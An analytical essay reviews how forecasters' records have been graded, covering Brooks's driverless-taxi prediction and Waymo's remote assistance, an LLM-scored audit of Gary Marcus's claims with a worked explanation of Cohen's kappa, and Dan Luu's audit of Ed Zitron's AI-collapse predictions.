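Most of the argument about Waymo concerns one line in the 2018 table. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032, even one limited to part of the city. He commented that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already pick up and drop off passengers this way.

In January 2024, Brooks wrote that such a service had looked close "until the dirty laundry came out". Cruise had admitted that people stepped in to help its cars a few percent of the time, and Brooks assumed the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise. A year later, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he added that there were "humans in the loop" and that the cars were less flexible than human drivers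 about where they stopped.

By summer 2026 Brooks seems to have treated the matter as closed. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists six self-driving predictions with dates still to come, and this one isn't among them. He used Waymo as an example of why he wants "to claim accuracy" when something arrives in a different form than people promised.

Brooks wrote in January 2025 that, according to reports, the self-driving cars got help every one to two miles, but he didn't say whose reports. A year later he wrote that it was "believed to be every few miles", again without a source. A reader, sashank_1509, had heard from friends that the figure was more than 100 miles, which is no better as evidence.

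bhelkey first cited official figures from California, where Waymo cars drove about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in 2024. A user called strange_quark, who claimed to have worked with such systems, explained that a disengagement means the car has gone back to full manual control, so these figures leave out remote advice. bhelkey accepted this and found a report that Cruise's cars had needed help about every five miles. He agreed that a car needing help so often wouldn't count as self-driving, but he thought Waymo had been much better than Cruise.

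Waymo knows how often its remote staff step in but won't disclose the figure. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this number, and all seven refused to provide it, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo's head of operations called the number "not material", The Verge reported, while assuring Markey that the company keeps detailed records. A letter from Markey's office mentions an anonymous former operator who said he had stepped in about 30 times a day. Nobody can convert that into a rate without knowing how many miles his cars drove.

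Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough check. It puts about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives more than four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of one person's work covers about 340 miles of driving. If the cars needed help every one to two miles, each person would have to answer a request every 11 to 21 seconds without a break. Some requests may take only a moment, but that pace is hard to believe, particularly since the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

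This makes Brooks's first figure very doubtful for early 2026, though the cars may have needed more help when he wrote it. His later "every few miles" is harder to rule out. At Cruise's rate of once every five miles, each person would get a request about every 53 seconds, which is demanding but possible. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles per ride, including empty miles, so that rate would mean about two requests per ride. One of Waymo's defenders on Hacker News had said he would consider self-driving to have arrived unless someone proved that humans stepped in several times per ride. Nobody has proved this, though Waymo hasn't published the figure that would rule it out.

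Another user, Animats, argued that the cars could not be getting help every mile or two because passengers would notice them stopping to wait. This is weaker evidence than the staffing figures, since a car might get an answer before it had to stop.

The kind of help matters as well as the amount. Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car's software, which can reject their advice, and they don't steer or brake. Brooks accepts that this differs from a driver taking the wheel, and his own example of a remote command is telling a car to go around a stopped truck. Still, the advice can decide what the car does. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

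The cars can also depend heavily on help even if they seldom need it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. Stopped cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service.

Brooks's original post contains three conditions that a grader could read loosely or strictly:

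| Condition | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Driverless" | Nobody drives the car, on board or remotely: met | Nobody helps the car during the ride: not met |
| "Arbitrary" stops | No fixed stops like those of a bus: met | Wherever the passenger asks: not met |
| A taxi "service" | Carries paying passengers: met | Makes money as a lasting business: not shown |
| Resolution | Failed in 2024 | Open until 2032 |

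No one can mark the prediction correct in 2026 under either reading. If Waymo's service counts, Brooks was wrong by eight years. If it doesn't, a service that does count could still appear before 2032.

The 2018 text fits the loose reading better on the first two conditions. Brooks mentioned that "actual unoccupied cars" had just appeared on public roads in Phoenix, and he treated this as the step beyond cars with a person in the front. He wrote nothing about remote staff. He used "arbitrary" to distinguish this service from an earlier stage with marked pick-up points. Waymo has passed that stage, even if it sometimes drops him half a block from his house.

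However, Brooks had raised his concern about human help in an earlier post, so he did not invent it to escape a bad grade. In that post, he objected to Uber's goal of having its safety drivers step in only once every 13 miles. He called that "hardly autonomous" and pointed out that nobody would accept a car that broke down so often. But those drivers sat in the car and took over the controls, so his standard doesn't apply directly to remote advice.

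The third condition is much more favorable to Brooks. In 2018 he wrote that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the real test was whether the owners of driverless taxis were making money. Waymo had annual revenue of about $350 million by the end of 2025, but it hasn't shown that it makes a profit. The prediction therefore remains open under this condition, and it will fail if Waymo becomes solidly profitable before 2032. This is the fairest way to grade it, because Brooks set the condition in advance and company accounts could eventually show whether it was met. It's odd that he relies instead on remote help, which he didn't mention in 2018 and which outsiders can't measure.

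He thinks the two are connected, because paying remote staff uses up some of the money a company saves on drivers. But one person on duty for every 43 vehicles costs little compared with a driver in each. The cars and the people who clean, charge and rescue them may be larger expenses.

In the summer post Brooks also loosened his definition of "driverless" for another prediction, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts "Waymo style services" and still expects to be right, since Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. The change was generous because it made that prediction easier to fail. But if he applied the same definition to the 2032 prediction, he could no longer use the argument about remote help.

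### The end of the long tables

Brooks announced in the same post that he was dropping the tables, mainly because few of his dates fall in the next several years and many technologies have developed in directions that nobody expected in 2018. He also wanted something easier to read on a small screen. He will still write a review every 1 January and mention each old prediction when its date arrives.

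Before setting the tables aside, Brooks graded seven predictions that weren't due until the end of 2026 or 2027. That left 19 open, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". Most of the early grades will probably hold. Electric cars will not triple their share of US sales in a few months, and Brooks knows of no robot that can reliably help an elderly person out of bed, let alone do that and several other tasks. The grade for weekly tourist flights to the edge of space is less clear. Brooks introduces that prediction as one of two that events have proved "correct", then writes a few paragraphs later that he was "too optimistic". He was right that the flights wouldn't start before 2022, but wrong that they would start by 2026.

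His reviews will now also follow five predictions about the decade to January 2036, which Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, had published in 2025:

1. The successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, and will matter mainly for materials and physics.
2. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the US. "No one else matters."
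3. Robot hands in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones, and walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism.
4. Researchers will find promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
5. Language models that can explain which data led to their answers will be key to good products, and companies will compete over ways to keep the models "boxed in".

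These predictions answer part of rexreed's complaint, because they describe what will happen and not just what won't happen yet. But they are harder for an outsider to grade. The old ones at least had a year attached, so a critic could point to Waymo in 2024 and count how early it was. Most of the argument over the new ones will be about words such as "pathetic" and "key". Brooks has already written that robot hands could improve "markedly" by 2036 and still be pathetic, so even great progress might not count against him.

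He has also begun to collect supporting evidence. In January 2026 he cited Google Gemini's links to its sources as a sign that companies were making their models explain themselves. A link can help a reader check an answer, but it doesn't show which training data produced the answer. A critic could fairly call this a charitable way to grade a prediction that still has ten years to run.

Outsiders will also find the old record less convenient to use. The tables put each prediction beside Brooks's original and later comments, so a reader could see how his account of the taxi service changed between 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 he promised to gather eight years of comments into one archive post. The summer post has the predictions and dates but not the comments, so anyone who wants to follow his reasoning has to read the old scorecards, which are still on his blog.

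The prediction about Waymo and Zoox is probably the easiest of the five to test. Readers on Hacker News were arguing about it in January 2026, when one reported that people had seen Teslas driving in Austin with nobody inside. Brooks dismisses Tesla's taxi service because it has kept human minders in or close behind its cars. A forecasting site could ask which companies will provide most paid US rides without a human on board in 2035, and Brooks will have been wrong if the answer is Tesla.

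## A machine-scored audit of 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus

Brooks's critics spent much of two long threads on a single line in one of his tables. In March 2026 Dave Goldblatt, who posts as davegoldblatt, published a far broader but less painstaking audit of Gary Marcus's newsletter. It was machine-scored, meaning that language models both extracted the claims and judged them.

The models extracted 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022, according to davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. Claude used its own judgement to grade each claim against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. ChatGPT scored separately across 164 themes, using documents published by AI companies. A final step, which Goldblatt calls "hybrid reconciliation", combined the two sets of scores. However, he told Hacker News readers that the figures in his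 essay about the results came from Claude's scoring, and that ChatGPT's was only a "conservative cross-check".

The audit recorded each claim as one line of data, with a date, a one-sentence summary, a type, a subject, a status and a "horizon", which seems to be the date by which the claim should come true. In one line from February 2023, Marcus claims that Level 2 self-driving, in which a human driver must watch the road, works in easy conditions but is nowhere close to handling real-world conditions. The type is "descriptive", the status is "supported" and the horizon is blank.

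That claim is a description of the cars of 2023, not a prediction. Habryka and Taylor graded forecasts, but Goldblatt's total mixes forecasts with descriptions, explanations and opinions, so the full headline of his summary, which ends "on Testable Predictions", is misleading. A critic can correctly identify the flaws in today's models and still predict poorly what next year's models will do.

### More right than wrong

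Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was "more right than wrong" on the claims that the evidence could settle. Marcus did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault. He did badly when he predicted that the AI market would collapse, about which Goldblatt wrote, "The crash hasn't come." In the Hacker News thread, Goldblatt said the evidence most strongly contradicted the claim that deep learning is "hitting a wall". He added that Marcus had made such claims more and more often, even as the evidence against them grew.

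He posted figures for two topics in the thread. Claude marked 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported, and 41 percent of 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. These figures are hard to compare because one counts successes and the other counts failures. About 68 of the hallucination claims were supported, which leaves 52 that Claude either contradicted or did not settle. If it contradicted all 52, Marcus was right 57 percent of the time. If it contradicted 12 and left 40 unsettled, he was right on 68 of the 80 settled claims, or 85 percent. About 37 of the bubble claims were not contradicted, and if Claude supported more than 26 of those, Marcus was right more often than wrong on that topic too. Whether he was "more right than wrong" therefore depends a good deal on how many claims are excluded as uncheckable.

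A user called latexr found it hard to believe that Marcus had ever said the crash would come by early 2026. If a forecast has no deadline, nobody can fairly mark it wrong just because the event hasn't happened yet. The verdicts also reflect only what had happened by the day Claude gave them. The Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported that stocks tied to AI data centres fell heavily on 5 November 2026, and Marcus wrote in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, that the bubble "may finally have popped". A new run of the same audit might mark some of the 63 claims differently, though the fall in share prices doesn't prove him right.

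Another commenter, dakolli, took the results to show that Marcus was "becoming more accurate with each year that goes by". atleastoptimal accepted the trend but gave Marcus little credit, arguing that he had learned to criticise language models only where most people already agreed and to keep his grander claims unfalsifiable.

The method could also produce such a trend even if Marcus had not changed. His recent forecasts have had less time to fail. Claude also marked every claim against the evidence of March 2026, so it may have penalised old descriptions that were true when he wrote them. For example, if Marcus wrote in 2022 that language models could not do some task, and they became able to do it in 2024, his claim would be supported if graded as of 2022 but contradicted if graded as of 2026. Older claims are more likely to be marked down this way. To tell these explanations apart, someone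 would have to separate the forecasts from the descriptions and grade each description as of the day he published it.

### Verdicts without reasons

The repository includes the line "All verdicts are LLM-scored, not human-verified." latexr quoted it and said the whole thing could be "slop" or not, and that no one knew. Goldblatt called this a fair critique. He said he had made the data public so people could check it, and asked them to tell him about any incorrectly scored claims. latexr refused because he thought Goldblatt should have done that work himself.

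Publishing the data was useful, because readers found problems within an hour or two. But asking the public to report mistakes cannot show how common they are, since people check the claims that already seem suspicious. Goldblatt could have estimated Claude's error rate to within about ten percentage points by marking 100 randomly chosen claims by hand, less than 5 percent of the total.

A user called dvt tried to check some of the verdicts but found nothing to check them against. One claim marked "supported" was that Tesla's names for its driving software, "Autopilot" and "Full Self Driving", mislead customers about what the cars can do and so potentially cause accidents and deaths. dvt agreed that Tesla's marketing was deceptive, but asked who had said that it might have killed people.

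Goldblatt answered that there was evidence for this, including investigations by the US road safety regulator and crashes in which the name had been cited as a factor. But he admitted that the dataset included none of it. "Right now it's just 'Claude said so,'" he wrote. He accepted that without sources the dataset was closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict.

The Tesla claim would be hard for a careful human to grade too. It has two parts, that the names mislead people and that this may lead to deaths, and the word "potentially" makes the second part very hard to refute. Claude gave both parts a single mark with no written reason, so readers can't tell whether it looked for evidence of deaths or just accepted that they were possible.

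Claude could also have answered weak objections in advance by giving a one-sentence reason with each verdict. For example, dvt also questioned the verdict on Level 2 self-driving, on the grounds that Waymo would probably disagree with it. But Waymo's driverless taxis aren't Level 2, so the claim doesn't cover them.

### Language models judging claims about language models

Goldblatt used language models to grade Marcus's claims, many of which are about how unreliable language models are. He called this circularity the project's real weakness and said he had no "clean answer" to it beyond inviting people to check the data. A user called rvz pointed out that if Marcus welcomed the favourable result, he would be trusting the kind of system he tells others not to trust.

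The verdicts still have some value despite the circularity. Marcus could fairly call a judge that is wrong one time in five unreliable, but 2,218 verdicts from that judge would still contain a lot of information. Readers need to know how often the judge errs, which they could have learned from the random sample, and whether the errors favour one side.

Marcus criticises Anthropic and OpenAI, which built the two judges, so the models might be biased against his claims. His favourable score suggests that any such bias was not very strong. The models could also be biased in his favour. Their training data probably included thousands of articles complaining about hallucinations, so they may mark a claim about hallucinations as supported because it is familiar.

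Claude's verdict on a famous claim may partly repeat what other people have written about it, since Marcus's posts and the arguments about them have been public since 2022. A May 2026 study of automatic fact-checking by Lenz, a fact-checking platform, took more care to avoid this problem. It gave five leading models 1,000 claims that Lenz users had recently submitted. The study's author explained in a thread on Frontpage that the models' training data almost certainly included well-known collections such as PolitiFact's, so a model might repeat a published verdict instead of assessing the claim.

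The documents used in ChatGPT's scoring came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. dvt asked why OpenAI's blog would corroborate a claim such as "OpenAI sucks!" and described company blogs as inoffensive corporate prose. Goldblatt replied that dvt was reading about the cross-check, not the primary scoring. That was accurate but offers little reassurance, because the primary scoring has no published sources.

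Company documents are stronger evidence for Marcus's claims than against them. If OpenAI admits that its models invent facts, that strongly supports Marcus, because the company had good reason to keep quiet. A problem's absence from its blog is hardly evidence against him. A scorer who counts such omissions as contradictions will be too hard on Marcus, which may be part of what Goldblatt meant by "conservative". dvt suggested adding posts from Reddit or Hacker News for variety, but court records, company accounts and independent tests would be better for most of these claims.

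### What it means for two scorers to agree

Goldblatt defended the verdicts mainly by saying that the two scorings agreed on the "high-confidence clusters", such as security vulnerabilities and bubble predictions, though they disagreed on edge cases. He gave no rate of agreement in his replies. Even a high rate might have been weak evidence that the verdicts were right, because two scorers who mark nearly everything "supported" will agree most of the time regardless of their accuracy.

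Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the agreement that two scorers reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In an invented example, two scorers mark the same 100 claims, and each marks 90 as supported and 10 as contradicted. They give the same mark to 84 claims. If each had assigned those marks at random, both would have chosen "supported" for about 81 claims (0.9 × 0.9) and "contradicted" for about one (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree on about 82 percent of the claims by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. The table compares them with another invented pair, who also agree on 84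 claims but each mark half of the 100 claims as supported.

| | Each scorer supports 90 of 100 | Each scorer supports 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 82 | 42 |
| Both say "contradicted" | 2 | 42 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The two scorers in the left-hand column each found ten false claims, but only two claims were on both lists. A reader who wanted to know where Marcus had gone wrong would therefore get a mostly different answer from each scorer.

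Agreement about clusters is weaker still, because Claude and ChatGPT could both find that Marcus did badly on the bubble and yet disagree about which of his claims were wrong. They agreed where confidence was high, but any two graders would tend to mark those claims the same way. They disagreed on the edge cases, which are a better test of the method.

Kappa measures only whether the scorers agree, not whether they are right. Two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, and if they shared every mistake, kappa would be 1. Giving Claude and ChatGPT different evidence reduced the risk of shared mistakes a little, but only a comparison with careful human scores can measure that risk.

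Raw figures can also make scorers look worse than they are. Lenz reported that its five models disagreed on 67 percent of the claims. In the Hacker News thread *Five frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of 1k real-world fact-check claims*, Simon Willison posted the instructions, which made each model choose between "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" and "False". He gave the example of a claim that all almonds are grown in California, which counted as a disagreement because four models answered "False" and one answered "Misleading". If each model independently gave the usual answer 80 percent of the time, all five would give it for only about a third of the claims (0.8⁵ = 0.33), which is roughly the share on which Lenz's models agreed.

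Lenz's author invited this kind of criticism. He asked readers what they thought of his use of ordinal alpha, a statistic related to kappa that treats "False" against "Misleading" as a smaller disagreement than "False" against "True". He also planned to have people label every claim, to compare the models with a human standard. Goldblatt's dataset also needs human labels for every claim.

### Easy claims and the argument they support

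A user called cortesi looked through the final data and concluded that it revealed "absolutely nothing" about Marcus, because so many of the claims marked as supported were vague, obvious or matters of opinion. One was "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Another was that the public "hasn't quite realized what's not possible yet". Claude also marked as supported the claim that "loads of things scale, but not at all", which makes no sense as worded, though cortesi may have copied it incorrectly.

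This fault is common in such collections. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) reviewed a large number of claim datasets and found that most contain many items whose truth may be impossible to evaluate. Goldblatt had set out to extract "every testable claim", but cortesi's examples suggest that the models applied "testable" loosely.

Easy claims can greatly inflate a critic's score. Suppose a critic makes 60 claims that nobody would dispute and 40 that people do dispute, and is right about all of the 60 and 15 of the 40. His total is 75 percent, but he scores only 38 percent on the disputed claims. Repeated claims, like the overlapping items on Marcus's list for 2025, can also distort a total. Lenz raises this concern about its own data, since claims that cluster around the same topics and news events make the statistics look more certain than they are.

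Still, cortesi went too far. He picked out half a dozen bad examples from more than two thousand claims, and nobody in the thread counted how many others were like them. The audit still has some value if a tenth of the claims are empty, but its headline has very little if half are.

Several readers thought the individual claims were beside the point. A user called bananaflag agreed with Marcus that language models were unreliable and insecure but didn't conclude that they would "amount to nothing". logicprog, who said he used to be a fan, argued that Marcus lists real faults, ignores the tools developers build to deal with them, and then uses this one-sided picture to justify sweeping conclusions. The audit's scores don't reflect such omissions because it covers only what Marcus wrote.

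logicprog added that Marcus spends much more time on the sweeping conclusions than on the specific faults. Goldblatt's numbers give that little support as far as the bubble is concerned, since there are nearly twice as many claims about hallucinations. But those two topics make up only about 8 percent of the dataset, and Marcus's other broad claims, such as the one about a wall, would have to be added.

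Another user, 1123581321, proposed scoring "chains of claims" and marking down a true claim when Marcus uses it to support a false one. It would be better to grade the true claim on its own, and to grade the conclusion and the step leading to it separately, because hallucinations are real even if someone draws the wrong conclusion from them. A grader would also need to establish what the conclusion was, and Marcus's readers disagree about that. When bananaflag implied that Marcus expects language models to amount to nothing, albatross79 asked whether he had ever said so, and took his thesis to be that language models on their own aren't real AI. Another user, bayarearefugee, argued that the models could become essential to office work even if the companies now spending billions on them failed to earn the money back.

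### Thousands of verdicts and seven arguments

The first commenter in the thread couldn't wait to see Marcus's rebuttal, and dakolli asked why he would need one when the results mostly backed him up. Marcus does not appear to have responded. He did not comment in the first hours of the discussion, and none of his newsletter's headlines from October and November 2026 mentions the dataset. Marcus had told Habryka that he would answer a balanced investigation. Goldblatt's audit covers less than four years, but it is closer to that than a grade for one tweet is.

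The audit also avoids a problem that Habryka could not avoid: Marcus had chosen the seven predictions. Goldblatt included everything Marcus published in his newsletter, even claims Marcus might not have chosen. Only a collection of that size can show that a writer does better on one subject than on another, or that he repeats a claim more often as the evidence turns against it. The count of how often Marcus wrote about a wall is one of the more trustworthy results because it depends only on Claude's ability to recognise the topic, not on its verdicts.

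A large sample also limits the effect of any single mistake. Changing one verdict out of 2,218 moves the score by less than 0.05 percentage points, while changing one grade out of seven can move it by 14. But a larger sample helps only when the mistakes go in both directions. If Claude tends to mark any reasonable-sounding claim as supported, grading another ten thousand claims will not correct that bias.

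Habryka, who gave Marcus 3.25 out of 7, explained every mark, so Marcus and the commenters could dispute his reasons one by one. A reader who disagrees with Claude's verdicts, for example because they think Marcus was wrong about Tesla or right about the bubble, can see the mark but has no reasoning to dispute.

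## Ed Zitron's predictions of an AI collapse, checked by Dan Luu

Ed Zitron doesn't publish a yearly scorecard, so anyone who wants to grade him first has to find his predictions in long newsletters, a weekly podcast and many interviews. When Luu did this in September 2026, he started from a screenshot of a Reddit post mocking Zitron's record. The post came from a forum for people enthusiastic about rapid AI progress, and Luu wondered whether its choice of predictions was biased.

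Luu disclosed that he owns shares in AI companies through index funds, that his startup investments include relatively little AI, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI lab. Some of Zitron's readers have written to Luu claiming that he works at Nvidia, which he doesn't. Luu plainly can't stand Zitron's work, and that is a more likely source of bias than money. He gave up on one talk after 90 seconds, and he admits that reading so much bad reasoning makes it hard not to get sloppy when checking it.

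### How Luu chose the predictions

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking it to favour right or wrong ones. He removed predictions that no event could refute and those he considered tautologies. He also removed some that he thought ChatGPT had misread, most of which would have counted against Zitron.

The Reddit poster had similarly misread Zitron's prediction about OpenAI, marking him wrong for saying it would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu didn't give Zitron credit because OpenAI itself expected to spend more than it earned, which made one of the two outcomes almost certain.

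Luu is right that the prediction carried little information, but leaving it out removes a success from Zitron's record. Luu had been more lenient with Kurzweil, whom he credited with predicting that the world economy would not collapse. A few more such successes would probably not make Zitron's record good, but they would make "nearly all wrong" sound less dramatic.

ChatGPT may also have biased the list toward mistakes without being asked to, because it probably finds the predictions that people quote most often, and people like to quote a famous skeptic's mistakes. It would be fairer to pick posts at random and have several people list the predictions in them before anyone checks whether they came true. Luu suggested that a team of independent raters would do the job better, but doubted that anyone would want to make the effort.

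According to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026), Luu scored Zitron's predictions up to November 2025. He chose that cutoff because most of the later predictions he saw either could not fail or had not yet come due, not to make Zitron look bad. In one post, Zitron had written that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that he would rather describe what the bubble's popping would consist of. Luu noticed fewer dated predictions after that.

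Someone who predicts a collapse will inevitably score badly on a list like this during a boom, because every deadline that passes adds a failure and the successes can come only when the boom ends. Luu published his audit about two months before AI shares fell sharply.

### Dying companies, Gemini and Cursor

Luu examined one talk in detail. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into everything out of desperation. Luu compared this with their results:

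| Company | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2023 | Operating profit, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | $47 billion | $83 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | $84 billion | $129 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | $101 billion | $143 billion | 18% |

These companies clearly know how to grow. Luu's measure, operating profit, is sensible because it excludes paper gains on shares in AI start-ups. Zitron's evidence about Meta was a fall in Facebook's monthly users reported by Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic from outside. Luu calls that number an outlier and says most other estimates show Facebook's users increasing.

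Luu admits that Meta could still be dying and not have died yet, but doesn't think Zitron meant that. One of Luu's own numbers gives Zitron some support. In the first half of 2026, Meta's operating profit grew by only 10 percent while its revenue grew by 30 percent, so its costs must have risen by roughly 45 percent. That fits Zitron's complaint that these companies spend too much, but it doesn't support his claim that they can't grow.

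Zitron was also wrong about Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google forecast that Gemini would have 500 million users by the end of the year, and Zitron called the number "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", naming the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini reached 750 million. Dennis Snell, who commented on Luu's essay, pointed out that this prediction conflicts with Zitron's claim that companies force AI into all their products, because a company that does so can push its user count as high as it likes. Zitron had called the number itself unrealistic, so he was wrong even if many of those users never went looking for Gemini, which is his best excuse.

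He was further off about Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Luu's entry on it. Zitron had said that the company was dying and would sell at a fire-sale price, and that even $10 billion was not plausible. It sold in 2026 for $60 billion. Zitron had nothing against the product, which he called a tool "that developers actually like" in Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*. He was predicting what a buyer would pay, so he was wrong even if the buyer overpaid, as a defender might argue. Someone who believes in a bubble should also expect buyers to overpay.

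Zitron's failed prediction about when the AI bubble would pop is the simplest to grade. When someone asked him to guess, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". That quarter ended on 30 June, and US shares reached a record high in October.

### Whether the models stopped improving

Luu cares more about what the models can do than about company valuations, and he thinks Zitron's predictions about capabilities were his worst. In 2024 Zitron argued that hallucinations were about as rare as they would ever be, which would have kept AI at that year's level. Luu had noticed at the time that a programmer could get fairly good code by running a model in a loop until the program compiled and passed its tests.

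A Hacker News user, simianwords, collected more of Zitron's statements from 2024, including one that generative AI could only get better "in a linear fashion". Another user, abroszka33, replied that most benchmarks do show linear improvement, so Zitron was right. The phrase does allow steady progress, which can add up to a lot in two years. But Zitron also said he saw no signs that the design behind these models could do "significantly more than it currently does". Later models did significantly more with essentially the same design.

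Zitron also wrote in 2024 that waiting a year wouldn't truly fix AI video. simianwords thought comparing videos from then and now was enough to refute this. james2doyle defended Zitron, saying that by "fixed" he meant AI video would become a business worth its cost, and pointed out that OpenAI's video app Sora no longer existed. Sora's closure is fair evidence about the business, but james2doyle seems to be reinterpreting "fixed", unless Zitron was discussing costs when he wrote the sentence.

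Zitron has made similar claims about the recent past. He said in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for more than a year, and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu didn't score these claims because they aren't predictions, but he noted that together they imply almost no progress since December 2023. He allowed that Zitron may have been speaking loosely, and that Zitron admitted to limited improvements in mid-2026. In IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, Zitron said that models "might be better at coding". That is a large exception, because coding is one of the main things companies pay for.

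### How much one confident miss proves

Luu gives considerable weight to how sure Zitron sounds. Besides the remark about firing Pichai, Zitron said he was surprised that one of OpenAI's forecasts wasn't "some kind of financial crime", and OpenAI has met that forecast so far. Luu assigns probabilities to his own serious predictions and says he has never been wrong about one he felt nearly that sure of. He would put Zitron's confidence in some predictions at 99.9999 percent or higher. If that level of confidence were justified, the chance of getting even one of twenty such predictions wrong would be about one in 50,000.

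If Luu is right about the probabilities, it matters much less how he selected the predictions, because even an unfair auditor who looked only for failures would find few by a forecaster who is almost never wrong.

But Zitron didn't give probabilities, not even a "100% sure" like Brooks's. Saying an executive should lose his job is an insult, and readers would translate it into different probabilities. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that taking strong positions with no room for doubt is the surest way to build a following. If so, Zitron's certainty may be partly a matter of style. If he was really about 90 percent sure, he would expect one in ten of these predictions to fail, and a critic could find plenty of failures in a body of work this large. To show overconfidence, Luu would need to know what share of Zitron's confident predictions came true.

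Luu also mentions the Brier score, a common measure for forecasts with probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1, so a failed prediction made with 99.9999 percent confidence scores almost exactly 1. But a forecaster who made twenty such predictions and missed only one would average about 0.05, much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 percent. Zitron's Brier score is bad because he missed nearly everything on Luu's list, so the result again depends on which predictions were chosen.

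Even on the more generous reading, Zitron's record is poor. He was wrong about Gemini, Cursor, the date of the crash and whether models would improve. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure of his predictions should also have a long list of equally bold successes if he makes that many mistakes, and Zitron's defenders haven't produced one.

### The spreadsheet and the change of argument

Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning is a bigger problem than his record. Luu's best example comes from Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI. Zitron had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and suggested that something was wrong with the company's own figures. Lee checked the spreadsheet behind the estimate and found that it left out 1–10 February and 21 October to 1 November, counted 1–10 March twice, and treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one, and someone else noticed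 that it included a 30 February.

The spreadsheet was short by about 41 days, most of them in the autumn, when Anthropic was earning more than in the spring. Anyone could have caught the mistake by adding up the days. According to Lee, the numbers work out once the errors are fixed. The correction removes Zitron's evidence for an accusation, but it doesn't make any of his predictions wrong.

In The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, Kelsey Piper compared Zitron's writing from 2024 and 2026. In March 2024 he asked whether AI had peaked. He quoted companies telling investors that AI had added nothing to their revenue, and argued that the models would have to get much better to pay for themselves. Piper says she found this plausible at the time. But Zitron also predicted that the models wouldn't get much better or much cheaper to run. By 2026 a model as good as GPT-4 cost about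 a thousandth as much to use, and about 30 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a deal with one of the leading AI start-ups.

Piper found that Zitron repeatedly announced the bubble's end in those two years while his reasons changed. In 2026 he relied much more on accusations of fraud. When OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, he wrote that he would bet the company was counting free usage as sales, though he had no proof. He also doubted Anthropic's numbers, largely because they had grown so fast.

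Piper calls this "basically an admission" that the economic argument had failed. That goes a little too far, because a writer can find a new reason to believe something without giving up the old one. Zitron also still predicts the same collapse, so he hasn't quite moved the goalposts. But if he treats high revenue as a sign of fraud, neither good results nor bad ones can count against him.

She also noticed that two of Zitron's complaints are in tension. He says that AI companies are building far more data centres than they can use, and that many of the promised data centres aren't being built. If the second is true, the first is less of a problem. Both could be true of different companies, but he would have to say which.

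In *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, Nick Heer agreed with most of Piper's article but objected to her calling Zitron a skeptic. He thinks a skeptic asks questions in good faith and builds a view from the answers. In his view, Zitron is now closer to conspiracy thinking. Heer is no fan of the AI companies and wants them to have better critics.

### Zitron's answers and his economic case

Zitron doesn't appear to have replied to Luu point by point. Vanity Fair asked him one question about his wrong predictions since 2024, and according to Heer, he brushed it aside by saying he had learned a lot in those two years. He conceded something with that answer but didn't specify which predictions he would take back. Heer also pointed out that Luu had found wrong predictions from as late as November 2025.

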